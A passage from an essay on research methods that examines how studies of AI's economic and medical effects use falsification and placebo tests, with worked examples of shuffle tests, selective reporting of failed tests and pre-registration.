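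To test the Polish claim, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare both groups with AI switched off. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with 90% power would take about 1,100 patients per group, and more to allow for differences between doctors.

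## How often AI studies use these tests

The colonoscopy researchers did not use several possible negative controls. A search found no published count of falsification tests in AI studies, so it is unknown how common such omissions are in AI research. The closest available evidence is a few counts from other fields.

### Counts from other fields

The most useful count comes from economics. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, reviewed 140 highly cited papers that five leading journals published between 2013 and 2023. All the papers used an instrumental variable, as did the study of AI adoption at European firms, and 51% included falsification tests. Of the papers with tests, 75% used a negative control outcome, often the main outcome measured at an earlier date, and 24% used a stand-in for the instrument, which works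 like a negative control exposure.

The figure for ordinary papers could be lower, since these were among the most cited in the field. The reported figure also depends on a word search. According to their appendix, Danieli and colleagues searched for terms such as "falsification", "balance" and "valid", and counted papers with none of them as having no test. They don't list "placebo", but few papers can defend an instrument without using the word "valid", so the search probably missed little.

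The rate in political science looks much lower, although the measure is cruder. Eggers and colleagues report that, by the late 2010s, about 5% of articles containing the word "test" in seven leading journals also mentioned placebo tests. Many of the other 95% presumably made no causal claim that needed one. Of the 110 placebo tests they catalogued, 64 changed the outcome, 34 the treatment and only 12 the population. The catalogue can't provide a better rate because it doesn't show how many studies ran no placebo tests.

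*The State of Use and Utility of Negative Controls in Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (2024), the review of 184 drug studies mentioned in the first section, included only studies that used negative controls, so it can't show how often drug studies use them. Of the studies it reviewed, 81% used the controls to detect bias and 9% used them to correct it.

A usage rate counts bad tests along with good ones. Danieli and colleagues found that most papers with a stand-in for the instrument tested it incorrectly. One of their examples is a study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian of whether American food aid prolongs conflict in the countries that receive it. The instrument is the American wheat harvest, because the United States gives more aid after a good one. Weather might affect both harvests and conflicts, so crops that are not sent as aid, such as oranges and grapes, can serve as controls. But grape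 and wheat harvests tend to rise and fall together, so the analyst has to hold wheat fixed, for the same reason as with the holiday app at the ticket firm. The grape test fails without that step (*p* = 0.007) and passes with it (*p* = 0.123). Only about a quarter of the papers that ran this kind of test held the instrument fixed.

Using too few controls causes the opposite error. Among the papers with tests, 35% used a single negative control. Danieli and colleagues reanalysed a well-known study of how Chinese imports affected American manufacturing jobs. The study passed with one control outcome (*p* = 0.593) but failed when they tested 52 outcomes and corrected for the number of tests (*p* < 0.001). They warn that such a failure may mean only that the model wrongly assumes linear relationships. Even so, a simple tally would have recorded this study as having run a test and passed.

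### How to count AI studies

Measuring how often AI studies use these tests requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its tests. A search for "placebo" and "ChatGPT" would miss papers without placebo tests. A better starting point is the list of 15 studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give as research on questions similar to their own, because they chose the studies by subject (AI and employment). For each study, a reader could record whether it shows pre-trends, uses a placebo date, uses a placebo population or negative control, calculates formal bounds such as Rambachan and Roth's, and reports any failed test.

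Some of these entries would take judgement. A paper that only describes trends makes no causal claim to falsify, so it should not count as having skipped the tests. Frank and colleagues, who are on the list, found that exposed jobs were already weakening before ChatGPT. This is their paper's main finding rather than a design flaw, though a coder might record it as a failed pre-trend test. Humlum and Vestergaard, also on the list, found that chatbot users already earned more in the months before ChatGPT.

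Fifteen studies would still give only a rough answer. If 8 of them had used a falsification test, the rate would be 53%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 79%. That interval is too wide to show whether AI researchers test their designs more or less often than the economists in the 51% count. The sample would also be mostly about American jobs, so it would not measure how often research on education, medicine or software uses these tests.

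Aguirre's *The Empirical Economics of AI* has a directory of 152 empirical papers on AI and labour markets, searchable by method, that could serve as a larger sample. If the papers were a random sample of such research and half of them used a test, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Some of the directory's annotations were generated by AI and are still under review, so coders would have to read the papers themselves.

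### A test that passes whatever the cause

Counting falsification tests can also give studies credit for tests that provide no evidence about confounding. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *AI as "Co-founder"*, a study of whether ChatGPT led to more start-ups in China. They divided the country into 166,156 areas of about 5 square kilometres each and labelled an area "high-AI" if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. About 6% of areas qualified. After ChatGPT's release, the high-AI areas gained about 5.0 more new firms per quarter than other areas in the same city, with a standard error of 1.4.

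In one of several placebo tests, Cai and colleagues randomly reassigned the high-AI labels 100 times and repeated the analysis each time. The shuffled labels gave an average effect of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The researchers argue that if underlying local trends had driven the main result, the random labels would have produced false effects too.

Suppose a city has four busy districts with AI patents and four quiet ones without. AI has no effect on new firms, but the end of pandemic restrictions adds 10 firms a quarter in each busy district and none in the quiet ones. Comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute those 10 firms to AI.

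There are 70 ways to put four labels on eight districts:

| Busy districts among the four labelled | Number of ways | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +10 |
| 3 | 16 | +5 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | −10 |

The average is exactly zero, so the study passes. The false effect of 10 even looks impressive, because only 1 shuffle in 70 matches it. The table would be identical if AI had caused the extra firms. Random labels are unrelated both to AI and to how busy a district is, so shuffling removes the confounder along with the treatment. The test therefore fails the second condition from the first section, that the suspected bias must be able to show up in the test. A biased study is as likely to pass as a sound one, so passing should not change a reader's confidence that the study is free of confounding.

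Shuffling can be used to answer the narrower question of how large an effect chance would produce if the labels were assigned at random, but even here it can mislead. The shuffled estimates in the start-up study vary about an eighth as much as the study's own standard error implies, probably because random labels land mostly on places where few firms open. As a result, the main estimate is 3.6 standard errors from zero but 30 standard deviations from zero when measured by the spread of the shuffled estimates.

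The concern about busy districts is plausible. China dropped most of its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and areas with AI patents may also have more shops and offices than their neighbours. The number of new firms increased most in retail, and it also rose in entertainment and catering. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps customer-facing businesses, but reopening would also have helped those businesses.

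Their other tests are more informative. In one, they replaced the AI label with a label for areas with more non-AI patents than their AI patents would predict. The estimate was 0.2 firms, with a standard error of 0.5. This is good evidence against the idea that ChatGPT's release coincided with a boom in inventive places generally, but not against a boom in busy shopping districts.

Another test comes closer to that concern. Cai and colleagues gave a placebo label to areas that had more new firms before 2019 than their AI patents would predict. Those areas gained 1.2 extra small firms a quarter after ChatGPT, a statistically significant effect, compared with 7.7 in the main analysis. Cai and colleagues stress the 85% reduction and say they had not expected zero, since such areas may have AI skills that patents don't capture. But the size of the reduction is hard to interpret, because the placebo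 label splits all areas in half, while the real one picks out the top 6% for AI patents, which could differ from the rest far more in how busy they are. For this bias to explain the whole effect on small firms, Rohde and Hazlett's *m* would have to be about 6.3, which is a large ratio, but the test doesn't rule it out.

Cai and colleagues also report a result that can serve as a negative control outcome. They used a language model to rate how much AI could help each kind of business. In high-AI areas, new firms of the kinds AI could help rose by 5.9 a quarter, while new firms of other kinds fell by 0.8. A boom in every kind of business would have raised both groups. Reopening might not have raised both, because it probably helped shops and services more than construction and manufacturing, where the estimates were small or negative.

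### Shuffles that keep the confounder

Researchers can fix a shuffle test by preserving the suspected confounder when they shuffle. Danieli and colleagues describe a study of whether people spend more when their coworkers do. Its instrument was based on economic shocks to the firms of distant contacts, and the worry was that these shocks came mostly from large firms, which might affect spending in other ways. The researchers randomly reassigned workers to employers but kept every firm the same size, so large firms still dominated the shuffled instrument and any bias they caused could still appear.

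The same fix works in the example city, provided the districts labeled as having AI patents aren't exactly the busy ones. Suppose three busy districts and one quiet one have AI patents, which makes the false effect 5. If every shuffle also labels three busy districts and one quiet one, every shuffle gives 5, which reveals the bias. If AI had been the true cause and had added 10 firms in each district with patents, the real labels would give 10 and the shuffled labels would average 2.5. Cai and colleagues could run this version by swapping labels only between areas of the same city that had similar numbers of new firms before 2020.

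Random dates have a similar weakness to random labels. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that publishers lost traffic after they blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Two of its placebo tests assign random blocking dates to publishers that never blocked, and these publishers' traffic shows no systematic fall afterwards. This is evidence against a general decline in news traffic. It can't rule out the more worrying possibility that publishers chose to block when they saw their own traffic starting to fall, because random dates are unrelated to publishers' decisions. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, also relies on random dates and locations for its placebo tests.

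Eggers and colleagues make a similar criticism of a common test in studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as a pass mark. Researchers often repeat the comparison at made-up cutoffs. But the usual concern is that people manipulate their scores to get over the real cutoff, and they have no reason to do that at a made-up one. Eggers and colleagues suggest that such tests are better for checking how often the method gives false alarms, which takes many made-up cutoffs.

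*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) tests whether a general improvement in data services could explain its results. It examines how financial analysts' reports changed after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform. Other data companies might have been improving their products at the same time, so the researchers repeated the analysis for reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ. They found no significant effects. Citing one of these companies is a negative control exposure, because a general improvement should affect those reports too.

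But the researchers left FactSet itself out of the regression, and that mistake could hide a bias here. Suppose the AI platform improves a report by 10 points, and 20% of the reports that cite a rival also use FactSet, compared with 60% of the rest. Reports citing a rival would improve by 4 points less on average than the others. If every rival had also improved its own product enough to add 4 points, the two effects would cancel, and the test would show no difference.

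### Failed tests that never appear

Even well-designed tests mislead if researchers publish only the ones that pass. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, checked for this in 377 papers from 11 journals. If every study were sound and reported all its tests, about 5% of the placebo tests would be significant by chance. In the average paper, 3.10% were significant (95% interval 2.2% to 4.0%). Some of the studies must have been biased, which should raise the expected share above 5%, so the true gap is probably larger.

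The shortfall is clearest for the most damaging failures, in which the placebo effect points the same way as the main result. Chance alone should produce these in 2.5% of tests, but they occurred in 1.29%. Failures in the opposite direction occurred in 1.82%, which is not significantly below 2.5%. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

A rough calculation shows how many failures may be missing. Out of 1,000 sound tests, 950 should pass and 50 should fail, 25 in each direction. If researchers publish all 950 passes, the published shares imply that about 12 of the 25 failures in the direction of the main result go unpublished, along with about 7 of the 25 in the other direction. These numbers are approximate because the calculation treats the average share per paper as the share of all tests. Standard errors that are too large would also make failures rarer, even if nobody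 hid any.

The median paper that Dreber and colleagues reviewed reported eight placebo tests. If eight tests are independent and the study is sound, there is a 34% chance that at least one will fail. Yet between 98.9% and 100% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported the design, depending on how four ambiguous cases are classified. Dreber and colleagues can't tell whether authors leave out failed tests or journals reject the papers that include them, but either way readers see too few failures.

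Some AI researchers publish their failed tests. Rismanchian and colleagues reported significant effects at false start dates, and He and colleagues reported that a fake model release appeared to work as well as the real ones. A few examples can't show how many other failed tests went unpublished.

Dreber and colleagues also suggest a stricter standard for passing, which requires the placebo estimate to be both statistically indistinguishable from zero and significantly different from the main estimate. The second ticket study meets only the first requirement, because its two estimates differ by 4, with a standard error of about 4.5 if the estimates are independent. The non-AI patent test in the start-up study meets both, since its estimate is more than three standard errors below the main one.

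### Registering tests in advance

A researcher registers a test by publicly posting a plan, before seeing the results, that specifies the data, the method and what will count as a failure. Readers can then check whether any registered test is missing from the paper.

The benefit is largest when the tests are weak. The placebo test in the second ticket study had a 32% chance of detecting a bias as large as the claimed effect. Suppose a researcher has five independent tests of that quality:

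| What the reader sees | Chance if the study is sound | Chance if it is biased | Odds that it is sound multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registered test, which passes | 95% | 68% | 1.4 |
| One pass, picked from five unregistered tests | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 1.003 |
| Five registered tests, which all pass | 77% | 15% | 5.3 |

A reader who starts at even odds would be 84% confident in the study after it passed five registered tests, but would learn almost nothing from a single pass on a test the researcher was free to choose. Tests within one study usually share data, so five passes would raise confidence somewhat less than this.

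Registration is uncommon in observational research, even in medicine. *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* examined 237 health studies that used existing data to imitate a randomised trial. Only 40 (17%) reported registering a protocol beforehand, and a protocol doesn't necessarily include falsification tests.

One obstacle is that the data often exist already. Dreber and colleagues point out that nobody can easily verify whether researchers looked at the results before they posted their plan. It is also hard to specify a sensible test for a complicated dataset without seeing it. A journal can remove the incentive to hide a failure by accepting a paper based on its plan, before the results are known, but this doesn't prevent researchers from looking at the data before they write the plan.

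Economists studying AI can partly get around this, because new payroll and employment records arrive every month. They could register tests now and run them on data from 2027. That would work for negative control outcomes and for placebo populations such as older workers, but not for placebo dates, which need older records.

For those, whoever holds the data could release it in stages. Dreber and colleagues did something similar by having a research assistant compile their list of papers and sign a promise not to hand it over until they had posted their plan. A payroll company or statistics office could likewise withhold its pre-2020 records until the researchers had registered their false start dates, the follow-up period for each, and how large an effect would count as a failure.
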